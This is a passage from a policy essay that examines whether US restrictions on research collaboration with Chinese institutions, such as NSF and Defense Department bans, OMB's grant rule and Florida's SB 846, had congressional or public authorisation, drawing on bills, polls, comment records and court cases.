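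| Rule and who made it | Legal authority | Did a recorded vote approve it? | Could Congress easily undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talent-programme certificates and training (Congress) | CHIPS and Science Act | Yes, in a large law | No |
| Defence ban on work with Section 1286 institutions (Congress) | NDAAs for fiscal 2025 and 2026 | Yes, in large laws | Probably, by not extending it |
| NASA's China ban (Congress; NASA applied it to universities) | Yearly spending laws | Yes for the ban, no for NASA's reading | Yes, by leaving it out |
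| NSPM-33 (President Trump, then OSTP) | The president's control of agencies, plus an NDAA section on disclosure | Only for disclosure of funding | No, though a president could |
| Names on the Section 1286 and 1260H lists (Defense Department) | NDAAs for fiscal 2019 and 2021 | For the lists, not the names | No |
| Names on the Entity List and SDN list (Commerce-led committee; Treasury) | Export-control and sanctions laws | For the powers, not the names | No |
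| Visa ban, Proclamation 10043 (President Trump) | Immigration law | For the power, not the ban | No |
| China Initiative (Attorney General Sessions) | General power to prosecute | No | By refusing money; the department ended it itself |
| NIH inquiries (NIH) | Terms of its grants | No | Only by limiting NIH's spending |
| NSF ban on restricted entities, proposed (NSF) | General power to set grant terms | No | By refusing money |
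| Country-wide grant rule, proposed (OMB) | General power over grant management | No | Yes; Congress has already delayed it |

The talent-programme certificate is the clearest example of a rule required by statute, because Congress itself wrote the definition and the duty to sign. Legislation also contributed to NSPM-33, a presidential memorandum. The fiscal 2020 defence law set up a White House task force to coordinate agencies on foreign interference in research, as Makowski reported in *Congress Set to Form Groups to Protect US Research Security*. AAU traces the memorandum to that group's work.

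Congress made part of the defence ban and the department made the rest. The statute covers only institutions on the Section 1286 list. According to AAU, the department's January 2026 memorandum also bars collaboration with companies on the Section 1260H list. Congress had told the department only to consider putting those companies on other restriction lists. If AAU has described the memorandum correctly, the extension is modest evidence of drift from what Congress voted for, though in a direction Congress had indicated.

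**Rules made under broad delegation.** Congress voted for the defence ban but left the Defense Department to name the institutions it covers, which later included Fudan. Congress did set criteria for the list. According to AAU's summary, it is for institutions that have engaged in malicious practices or "operate under the direction of the military forces or intelligence agency" of their country.

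Fudan is not a military academy, so the department's case presumably rests on malicious practices or a fairly loose reading of military direction. Either ground may satisfy the statute, but without published evidence, voters and most legislators cannot tell whether the department applied Congress's test or a broader one of its own.

Congress seems to want more institutions named. AAU's *NDAA 2026 Provisions of Note* cites a section of the fiscal 2026 law that requires an updated list of Chinese universities that conduct military research or host military laboratories. Legislators probably expect the list to be used.

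NASA decided that "China" in the Wolf Amendment includes Chinese universities. Congress has renewed the amendment every year since NASA put that reading in its guidebook, and members who disliked the reading could have corrected it by adding a few words. The renewals are still weak evidence that Congress approves, because staff tend to copy such clauses from one spending bill to the next.

Sessions could start the China Initiative without a new law because prosecutors always choose which crimes to pursue. NIH likewise used its ordinary power to question a grant holder. Congress had neither requested nor forbidden either programme. Both had a sound legal basis but little democratic authorisation for singling out China.

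### Attempts to revive the China Initiative

Congress held its clearest vote on the China Initiative after the programme ended. In September 2024 the House voted 237 to 180 for a bill to create a "CCP Initiative" with much the same aims at the Justice Department, but the Senate never voted on it.

House appropriators included language to restore the China Initiative in their plans for the Justice Department's fiscal 2024 budget, but the final spending law omitted it. They tried again for fiscal 2026, and the Initiative has still not returned under its old name.

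The House vote shows that a majority of that chamber wanted such a programme in 2024, but it can't retroactively provide the authorisation that was missing in 2018. The Senate's failure to act doesn't prove that senators opposed such a programme.

### The SAFE Research Act

In 2025, Congress came close to passing a funding ban that covered every research agency. Moolenaar offered the SAFE Research Act as an amendment to the fiscal 2026 defence bill, and the House included it in its version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) would have barred every research agency from funding a scientist if she or any of her research collaborators was "affiliated with a hostile foreign entity".

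The University of Washington's *fy26 ndaa conference bill is released* (2025) explains that the ban covered the previous five years and carried retroactive penalties. It counted study-abroad programmes, university facilities overseas and even taking part in a conference as collaboration. A chemist who had joined a workshop with a listed university in 2022 could therefore have lost a grant in 2026 over something that was lawful when she did it.

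The American Physical Society and university groups opposed the SAFE Research Act, AIP reported, and House and Senate negotiators left it out of the final bill in December 2025. The negotiations were private, so the public can't tell whether the negotiators rejected any government-wide ban or only this broad version. Members who supported the act could still vote for the final bill, and many presumably did.

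Congress extended the Defense Department's existing ban but dropped a proposed ban for every agency. Seven months later, the NSF announced its own ban.

### The bill that the NSF got ahead of

By then Congress had a narrower bill to consider, the Securing Innovation and Research from Adversaries Act. Senator Banks introduced it on 14 May 2026 as S. 4525, and Moolenaar introduced the House version, H.R. 8901, five days later. Both would bar researchers from using federal awards to collaborate with institutions that appear on any of many government lists. The NSF published its letter on 8 July, before either chamber had voted on the bill.

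| | Bill in the U.S. Congress | NSF letter |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as collaboration | Joint projects, co-authorship, sharing data or materials, joint laboratories, exchanges, joint supervision, and anything the agency head adds | Not defined |
| Whom it binds | Everyone who works on the award | Institutions, with stricter duties for senior/key personnel |
| Forbidden partners | Listed entities and anyone "associated with" one | Listed entities and their employees |
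| Activities outside the award | No restriction | Senior/key personnel may not hold posts at listed entities or take research support from them |
| Exceptions | Waivers by the agency head, reported to Congress | No waiver procedure set out |

The bill plainly counts a joint paper from funded work as collaboration, a question the NSF left to university lawyers. It would also apply to doctoral students and technicians, whom the letter mostly does not cover. The bill does not define "associated with", which is broader than "employed by". A doctoral student at Shanghai Jiao Tong would probably count as associated with the university, though the NSF's wording might not cover them.

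The NSF's letter goes further in one respect than the bill, whose sponsors are among the strongest supporters of restrictions in Congress. The bill covers only activity that is part of a federal award, while the letter would stop a senior researcher from holding an unrelated post at Beihang.

Under the bill, an agency head could grant a waiver for a collaboration that was necessary for national security, or essential for a clearly defined scientific, public-health or security purpose that "cannot reasonably be achieved without such collaboration". The agency head would then have 30 days to tell Congress who had received the waiver and why. This is the kind of advance control that McCubbins, Noll and Weingast described, because it lets legislators see how an agency is using its discretion. The NSF's letter contains no comparable reporting duty.

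The NSF said its policy was meant to match the Defense Department's rules and spare universities from following two systems, AIP reported. It may therefore not have been copying the bill. Moolenaar called the plan "commendable and commonsense" and urged other agencies to follow. He also asked Congress to pass his bill, so he did not think the NSF's action made a statute unnecessary.

There is a fairly good case for calling this drift. In 2022 Congress gave the NSF several security duties and protected open scientific exchange from one set of agency policies, but it did not ban joint work with listed universities. In 2025 it had the chance to impose a government-wide ban and did not. NSDD-189, the 1985 directive on open science, allows restrictions on unclassified research only if a statute provides for them. The Defense Department has such a statute for its ban, but the NSF has cited no equivalent.

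No statute forbids the NSF's policy, however, and Congress has never voted down a ban this narrow. Agencies routinely attach conditions to grants without a new law each time. A lawyer could also argue that a grant condition isn't a restriction on research as the directive means it, because the scientist may do the same work with other funds. The NSF has probably stayed within its legal powers, though its policy goes further than Congress had chosen to go so far.

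### The fiscal 2027 defence bill

Supporters of the ban also tried to attach it to the next defence bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), a draft dated 16 June 2026 with the sponsor's name left blank, reproduces Moolenaar's bill with some new exceptions.

One exception covers papers from large collaborations, with at least 25 co-authors or ten institutions. Another covers researchers named on a paper without their consent. A third lets researchers download, cite and analyse anything lawfully available to the public. These exceptions would cover an American who tested a listed institute's published AI model, and most physicists at the Large Hadron Collider.

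These exceptions would remove some of the least defensible effects of a ban. But the threshold for large collaborations is crude. It would exempt a paper with 25 authors even if three of them, one from Beihang, had done all the work, yet forbid a paper by those three alone. Still, the draft shows how the legislative process can improve a rule, because someone had evidently considered how scientists work and changed the text. The NSF's public comment process partly served the same purpose when the agency clarified that its ban would not cover open conferences.

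The fiscal 2027 bill probably does not contain the ban. The ban isn't among the floor amendments in the House Republican Cloakroom's guide, although the guide skips number 43. The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the bill by 44 votes to 12 after about 900 amendments, according to Donnelly's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*. The full House passed the bill on 22 July by only 216 to 212. Support fell because Democrats objected to the record cost, the war with Iran and a section on military cooperation with Israel (FOX 9's *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*, 2026), not because of research security.

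The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a different version by 18 votes to 9. Its section 220 would replace several overlapping provisions with one permanent Defense Department research-security programme, AAU reported. Universities that receive more than $50 million a year in federal research money would have to appoint a chief research security officer. NSPM-33 also sets a threshold at $50 million, so Congress may be about to write part of a presidential policy into law, which would be a reason not to describe that policy as drift.

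Section 224 would again extend the limit on defence-funded work with certain foreign institutions, according to the contents list in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared the full House's bill with the Senate committee's. Negotiators can add a section that neither chamber has debated, so the ban could still become law without a separate vote.

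### Elected presidents and persistent committees

Defenders of the agencies can reply that voters also elect the president and can choose someone else if they dislike these measures. NSF officials who tighten their rules under President Trump are carrying out the policy of an elected government, and it would be more worrying if they ignored him. President Biden kept NSPM-33 and the visa proclamation, so these measures have had the support of presidents from both parties.

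This is a good answer to the charge that nobody is accountable. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle used the term "coalitional drift" for policy that changes because new politicians have replaced those who made the original bargain. Much of the change since 2025 fits his description better than the idea that civil servants are pursuing their own agenda. Rebecca Keiser, for example, introduced the NSF's case-by-case review under Biden and was still a senior official there when the agency announced its ban under Trump.

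The president's election doesn't determine what Congress authorised. The Constitution gives Congress control of spending, and most research rules work by attaching conditions to money that Congress has appropriated. A presidential election also covers even more issues than a defence bill, and probably few people chose a candidate because of his policy on joint papers with Chinese scientists.

Supporters also point out that congressional committees demanded these steps. Moolenaar's committee, the Select Committee on the CCP, pressed for the restrictions, and he praised the Defense Department's university audits in its 19 October press release, *Moolenaar* (2026). According to AAU, the fiscal 2025 defence act requires the department to examine research awards periodically, so he could also cite a law for the audits.

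Pressure from a committee is much weaker evidence when no such law exists. Members often join a committee because they care more than their colleagues about its subject, so their views may differ from those of the whole House. Moolenaar's committee can investigate but can't send bills to the floor, which is why his own bill went to the House Science Committee. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can change people's legal rights and duties only by passing a bill through both chambers and presenting it to the president, so a chairman's letter may persuade an agency but can't authorise anything.

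### What may change in January 2027

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. S. 4525 and H.R. 8901 will each expire unless the current Congress passes it before the session ends on 3 January, and the sponsors of an expired bill will have to reintroduce it. Moolenaar will lose his chairmanship, and the House will have to decide whether to renew his committee.

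Democrats won't necessarily loosen the rules. They controlled both chambers when Congress passed the CHIPS Act, and many of them have voted for the defence laws. But Democrats on both appropriations committees asked the White House budget office to withdraw the country-wide grant rule entirely, according to AIP. Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate committee, asked it to drop the parts that would unduly burden scientific research. Banks was reportedly gathering signatures for a letter supporting the rule.

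If the new majority wants looser rules, divided government may make it harder for Congress to correct an agency. In the numerical example, an agency could safely choose anything between the House's 4 and the president's 8. If the House moves to 2 and the president stays at 8, the safe range widens to 2 through 8. Congress can cancel a recent agency rule by simple majorities under the Congressional Review Act, but the president can veto the cancellation.

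Congress can get around this problem mainly through spending laws, as it did in September when it delayed the grant rule in the stopgap law. That vote should be read as cautiously as the votes for research security, because members were mainly voting to keep the government open. But it showed that Congress can stop an agency when enough members care, even if the president supports the agency's plan. The delay expires on 11 December, so the outgoing Congress must decide whether to let the budget office finish the rule.

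## Public opinion, public comment and challenges by those affected

Most members of Congress voted on research security only as part of much larger bills, so their votes are a poor guide to what the public wants. Polls measure public opinion more directly, but pollsters ask about Chinese students far more often than about joint research.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Pew Research Center (2025) asked adults whether they supported or opposed limiting "Chinese students studying in the U.S." The Chicago Council on Global Affairs, a foreign-policy think tank, asked a similar question for *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) and *Americans Say US Tariffs on China Have Been Bad for Both Nations* (2026). The Committee of 100 paid the research organisation NORC to ask about a much stricter measure, a broad ban on students and researchers coming from China to do research.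 Collitt, Jao and Tsai (2026) reported the results in *Americans favor cooperation with China, despite Washington’s tougher approach*.

| Poll | Adults asked | Proposal | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collitt and colleagues, June 2025 | Over 2,000 | Ban Chinese students and researchers | 23% in favour | 34% in favour | 16% in favour |
| Chicago Council, July 2025 | 2,148 | Limit Chinese students | 41% in favour | 68% in favour | 17% in favour |
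| Pew, September 2025 | 8,750 | Limit Chinese students | 50% in favour | Majority in favour | Less support than among Republicans |
| Chicago Council, March 2026 | 1,025 | Limit Chinese students | 53% opposed | 69% in favour | 74% opposed |

Republicans and Democrats have become more divided over limits. The Chicago Council found that Republican support had grown from 57 per cent in 2019 to 69 per cent, while most Democrats remained opposed. Among Republicans, 77 per cent of those who identified with Trump's MAGA movement favoured limits, compared with 47 per cent of the rest. Overall support in Pew's polls fell from 55 per cent in 2021 to 50 per cent in 2025, mostly because of a drop among Democrats.

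Pew found more support than the Chicago Council did two months earlier. The gap is too large for sampling error alone to explain, and probably arose because the two organisations worded the question differently. Rasmussen Reports' *Voters Still Not Sold on Trump's Plan for 600,000 Chinese Students* measured support for admitting students instead, and found 43 per cent of likely voters in favour of the president's plan and 44 per cent against.

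Some of the support for limits has little to do with China. Pew asked half its sample about five countries, and 34 per cent wanted to limit students from Canada. If all of those people also wanted to limit Chinese students, only about 16 per cent of Americans would restrict China but not Canada. *Americans tend to view international students positively, though some support limitations* (2025) reports that 79 per cent thought it was good for American colleges to accept international students, so many people evidently like having foreign students but would prefer fewer of them.

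The most recent national poll question on research itself appears to date from July 2021, when 52 per cent favoured restricting the exchange of scientific research with China (Chicago Council, *Americans and US-China Trade Relations*). *Republicans and Democrats Split on China Policy* (Kafura and Smeltz 2021) reported that 73 per cent of Republicans favoured such restrictions and 59 per cent of Democrats opposed them. The 52 per cent figure is probably too high for 2026, because Democrats have since become much less willing to restrict Chinese students.

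### Why support for limits is not consent to a list

None of these poll questions was about a rule that the government has adopted or proposed. The grant bans don't limit the number of Chinese students in America, and a Chinese doctoral student at Ohio State can work on most federal grants. Someone who wants fewer Chinese students might see no harm in a paper written with Fudan's medical school, and someone who welcomes the students might still object to funding joint work with a missile laboratory, so the polls could overstate or understate support for the bans.

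Support also seems to depend heavily on how strict a proposal is. Half of Pew's respondents would limit Chinese students, but fewer than a quarter of NORC's would ban Chinese students and researchers from coming to do research. The NORC survey's sponsor had an interest in a low number, and its report describes the question in two slightly different ways. But NORC used a panel designed to represent American households, according to the *State of Chinese Americans 2025 Survey Methodology* (2025), and a gap this large is unlikely to come from wording alone.

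Yes-or-no questions also don't identify people who would support collaboration with conditions. *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 1,249 current and former officials, think-tank staff and scholars of international relations. Each read about an invented NSF proposal that was unclassified and had passed peer review, with a foreign partner randomly assigned to be in Germany or China. With a German partner, 68 per cent would fund the project without conditions. With a Chinese partner, 28 per cent would fund it without conditions, 60 per cent would fund it with conditions and 13 per cent would refuse. Among 7,154 scientists who took the same test, fewer than 5 per cent would refuse.

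These respondents are specialists, and the public might be stricter, but their answers still help distinguish between the rules. The scientists' most common condition was that the partner have no ties to the military or security services. A ban on listed institutions could reasonably apply that condition if the lists were accurate. The White House budget office's proposed ban on all work with China goes much further than most of these respondents wanted.

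Few voters could have an opinion about a particular list. Only 12 per cent of Pew's respondents knew that foreigners make up less than a tenth of American college students, and the Section 1286 list is far more obscure. Voters know just as little about most rules, which is one reason they elect other people to make them. But an official who cites a poll about students as support for listing Shandong University is claiming public consent to something the respondents were not asked about.

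### Who had a chance to comment

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, let anyone comment, and respond to important objections before issuing the final rule. The act exempts rules about grants, though agencies often take comments on them anyway. The 2018 export-control statute exempts additions to the Entity List from these requirements.

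| Rule | Could the public comment first? | Who can contest it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|
| OMB's country-wide grant rule (proposed) | Yes, for 45 days | People it harms, in court, once OMB finishes it |
| NSF ban on restricted entities (proposed) | On the draft grant guide, after the NSF had announced the ban by letter | Probably universities and grant holders, in court |
| Additions to the Entity List | No | The listed organisation, by written request |
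| Additions to the Section 1286 list | No | The department has published no procedure |
| Florida's 2023 law | Through the state legislature | People it harms, in court |

The Commerce Department has a good reason to list companies without warning, because a chipmaker that knew it might be cut off in two months would use the time to stockpile supplies. This reason is much weaker for a ban on joint research. Researchers given notice might hurry to finish a paper, but they couldn't complete future joint work in advance.

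The rules also give American partners very little standing to challenge restrictions. Beihang University can ask the Commerce Department to take it off the Entity List, but an American engineer who wants to send it a sensor can't request its removal. She can apply for an export licence or write to her member of Congress.

### Half a million comments

AIP reported that OMB had received 496,769 comments on its grant rule by the 13 July 2026 deadline and had published just over 50,000 of them by then. The news site STAT and researchers at the University of North Carolina analysed the published comments and found that about 95 per cent opposed the rule and 1 per cent supported it.

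Tech Policy Press' *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* sorted public comments on the rule by theme. Roughly two-thirds objected that politics would decide who got grants, and more than half worried about harm to peer review. About 3,300 comments came from patients, families and health advocates, while only about 30 came from universities and research institutions.

Nobody appears to have published a count of the comments about foreign collaboration, but some did address it. David Miller, a University of Chicago physicist who worked on the discovery of the Higgs boson, told OMB that such experiments "will continue, without American leadership" (Song, 2026, *How Trump’s “America First” Administration Could Shut U.S. Scientists Out*). But the China provisions were a small part of a very broad rule, and most commenters may not have noticed them.

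The total number of comments is also a poor measure of public opinion, because commenters were self-selected and people mildly in favour of the rule had little reason to comment. The American Physical Society, the geophysicists' society AGU and the campaign group Stand Up for Science all built tools to make commenting easier, according to Eos' *Proposed OMB Rule Change Approaches 100,000 Public Comments*.

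Comments matter more for their arguments than for their number, since a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored an important objection. Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026) reports that opponents were already threatening to sue in July. Research!America's *Comment on Proposed OMB Rule for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026) makes an argument they could use in court, that OMB would be using regulation to undo what Congress intended in hundreds of laws. It also faults OMB for not seriously analysing the costs and benefits.

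Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the changes the most significant since the government adopted its grant guidance, and asked OMB to extend the comment period by 90 days. OMB closed it on schedule. AIP reported that in her letter she objected to the power to cancel grants and to political appointees reviewing awards, so the letter is weak evidence that she opposes restrictions on work with China.

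The NSF's consultation was much smaller than OMB's but has had more effect so far, since the agency dropped the language it had taken from OMB's rule. OMB's rule was still a proposal on 7 December 2026, when Higher Ed Dive published McLean's *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (2026). However, Congress had caused at least part of that delay by blocking the rule.

### Campaigns and lawsuits

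Much of the harm from these policies has fallen on scientists of Chinese descent, and Asian American groups have led much of the opposition. In September 2021, 177 Stanford professors of many backgrounds asked the attorney general to end the China Initiative. Assistant Attorney General Matthew Olsen ended it five months later, citing the concerns of civil rights groups. The programme was an unusually easy target for the campaign because a single official could close it without a vote.

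John Yang, who leads the civil rights group Asian Americans Advancing Justice | AAJC, testified before Moolenaar's committee in June 2026 (*Testimony of John C. Yang*, 2026). He accepted that Chinese economic espionage was a real problem but asked for rules "calibrated to conduct, not ancestry". He wanted investigators to have specific evidence before opening a case, and agencies to report how many cases they opened, dropped and won. He also wanted scientists to be able to correct honest mistakes on disclosure forms without facing prosecution or dismissal.

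Yang's proposals would have helped Anming Hu, whom the FBI kept investigating after it had stopped believing its original suspicion, but they fit the newer bans less well. A ban on work with Beihang restricts an American scientist because of her collaborator's employer, regardless of her ancestry or whether she has done anything wrong. Yang's distinction doesn't settle whether that is fair.

Some scientists have won compensation in court or by settlement, though the best-known cases began before the China Initiative. Federal agents accused Sherry Chen, a hydrologist at the National Weather Service, of taking information from a database of dams and lying about a meeting with a Chinese official. Prosecutors dropped the charges, but the Commerce Department tried to fire her. A federal employment board ruled for her in April 2018, and in November 2022 the government settled her claims for about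 $1.8 million.

In 2015 prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, a physicist at Temple University, with sharing restricted technology, then dropped the case. Xi sued, and in May 2023 a federal appeals court allowed him to seek damages from the government but not from the FBI agent personally. Suits against universities are more recent. In 2025 Franklin Tao sued the University of Kansas for dismissing him, and Jane Wu's estate sued Northwestern.

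These cases each concern how officials or employers treated one person. A win can bring that person money and perhaps make future investigators more careful, but it doesn't change the lists or grant conditions. No court appears to have ruled on whether the Defense Department may withhold money from joint work with a listed university. A scientist challenging the ban would first have to show that she lost a grant because of it, which is hard if her university told her not to apply.

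### Florida's law on countries of concern

Florida's legislature restricted academic ties with China in 2023 by passing a law known as SB 846. Governor Ron DeSantis presented the package that included it as part of a "commitment to crack down on Communist China", WUSF (2025) reported. The law requires state universities to get approval from the board that oversees them before making agreements with universities in seven countries, including China, Russia and Iran. It also presumptively bars state universities from giving academic jobs to international students from those countries.

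Two Chinese doctoral students at Florida International University, Zhipeng Yin and Zhen Guo, lost the chance to work as teaching assistants for a stipend. They and a University of Florida professor sued in March 2024. ACLU of Florida's *Yin v. Diaz Complaint* (2024) describes the harm to their careers and argues that the law casts suspicion on anyone from China who seeks an academic job in the state.

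The plaintiffs argued that the state had intruded on federal control of immigration, denied them equal protection and violated due process, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Report and Recommendation on the Plaintiffs' Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). In late March 2025 Judge Jose Martinez blocked the law where it stopped students from taking university jobs that their federal visas allowed. The state appealed, and the appeals court narrowed the order to protect only the plaintiffs and set oral argument for April 2026, according to ACLU of Florida's *Yin v. Diaz* (2025). The law again applied to other Chinese students in the same position.

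The order's wording suggests that the conflict with federal immigration law persuaded the judge. That argument would not work against federal agencies such as the NSF or the Defense Department. Courts also give the federal government much more freedom than the states to treat foreigners differently. The same appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, declined in November 2025 to block a companion law that restricts Chinese citizens from buying property in Florida. According to Yang, the court left that law's main provisions in force because the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge them, so the decision is little help in predicting whether judges would uphold SB 846.

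Florida's procedure was more open than Washington's. Anyone could read the bill, and voters knew which legislators and governor were responsible for it. Yin and Guo, as foreign citizens, could not vote, but they could challenge a published text before a judge who could test the state's reasons. An American who loses a co-author because the Defense Department listed Fudan has far fewer means of challenging that decision.

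### Whether a majority's approval is enough

Supporters of restrictions can argue that voters elect governments to decide questions of security. How much risk to accept from a rival's universities is a political judgement, and scientists have no special right to make it for everyone else. If a joint project improves a Chinese missile, it endangers sailors who know nothing about the research. Supporters can also argue that the people a rule restricts tend to organise better than the much larger number it protects, so a government that always yielded to the most comments would fail to protect the public.

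Members of Congress have also argued for restrictions in public. In *From Ph.D. to PLA*, the House Select Committee on the CCP, chaired by Moolenaar, objected that American taxpayers were funding doctorates for Chinese students, including some with ties to China's military. Voters can read that argument and vote out the members who made it.

This argument is strong on how much risk the country should run, but weaker on who should bear the burden of reducing it. Suppose a rule gives each of 99 voters a benefit worth $1 and costs the hundredth $1,000. It passes by 99 votes to 1 and leaves the group $901 worse off. People of Chinese descent are less than 2 per cent of Americans, and foreign students can't vote at all, so most voters would hardly notice if a rule placed far too heavy a burden on these groups. In *Carolene Products* (1938), the Supreme Court suggested that judges might need to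 look harder at laws aimed at "discrete and insular minorities", because ordinary politics may fail to protect them.

Yang points to the Chinese Exclusion Act of 1882 and the wartime detention of about 120,000 Japanese Americans, both carried out by elected governments. Today's rules are far milder, and most sort people by employer. His comparison fits a ban on federally funded work with Beihang less well than it fits the Florida law, which sorts students by country, or investigations that begin with a Chinese connection.

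Public attitudes towards Chinese Americans also give some reason for caution about relying on majority opinion. Collitt and colleagues report that 27 per cent of Americans think people of Chinese descent in the United States are more loyal to China. In an experiment within the survey, respondents read an invented news article that blamed the theft of intellectual property on either "China" or the "Chinese government". Afterwards, 28 per cent of those who read about the "Chinese government" viewed Chinese immigrants very favourably, compared with 14 per cent of those who read about "China". If one word in an article can change opinion that much, majority opinion is an unreliable basis for deciding what burdens a minority should carry.

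Secrecy would be a problem even if no voter were prejudiced. Because the Defense Department doesn't publish its evidence, voters who sensibly approve of it keeping a list can't judge whether Fudan belongs on it, or vote against an official for a mistake they have no way of seeing. The department can fairly reply that publishing the evidence might expose a spy or an intercepted message.

The Defense Department need not publish all its evidence for putting an institution on the Section 1286 list. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), a federal appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and respond to the unclassified evidence behind a presidential order to give up its wind farms near a navy site. Fudan University probably couldn't claim the same right, because the Constitution generally protects foreign organisations only if they have property or a presence in the United States.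 Congress could still require the department to publish an unclassified reason for each name on the list, as the Commerce Department already does for the Entity List.
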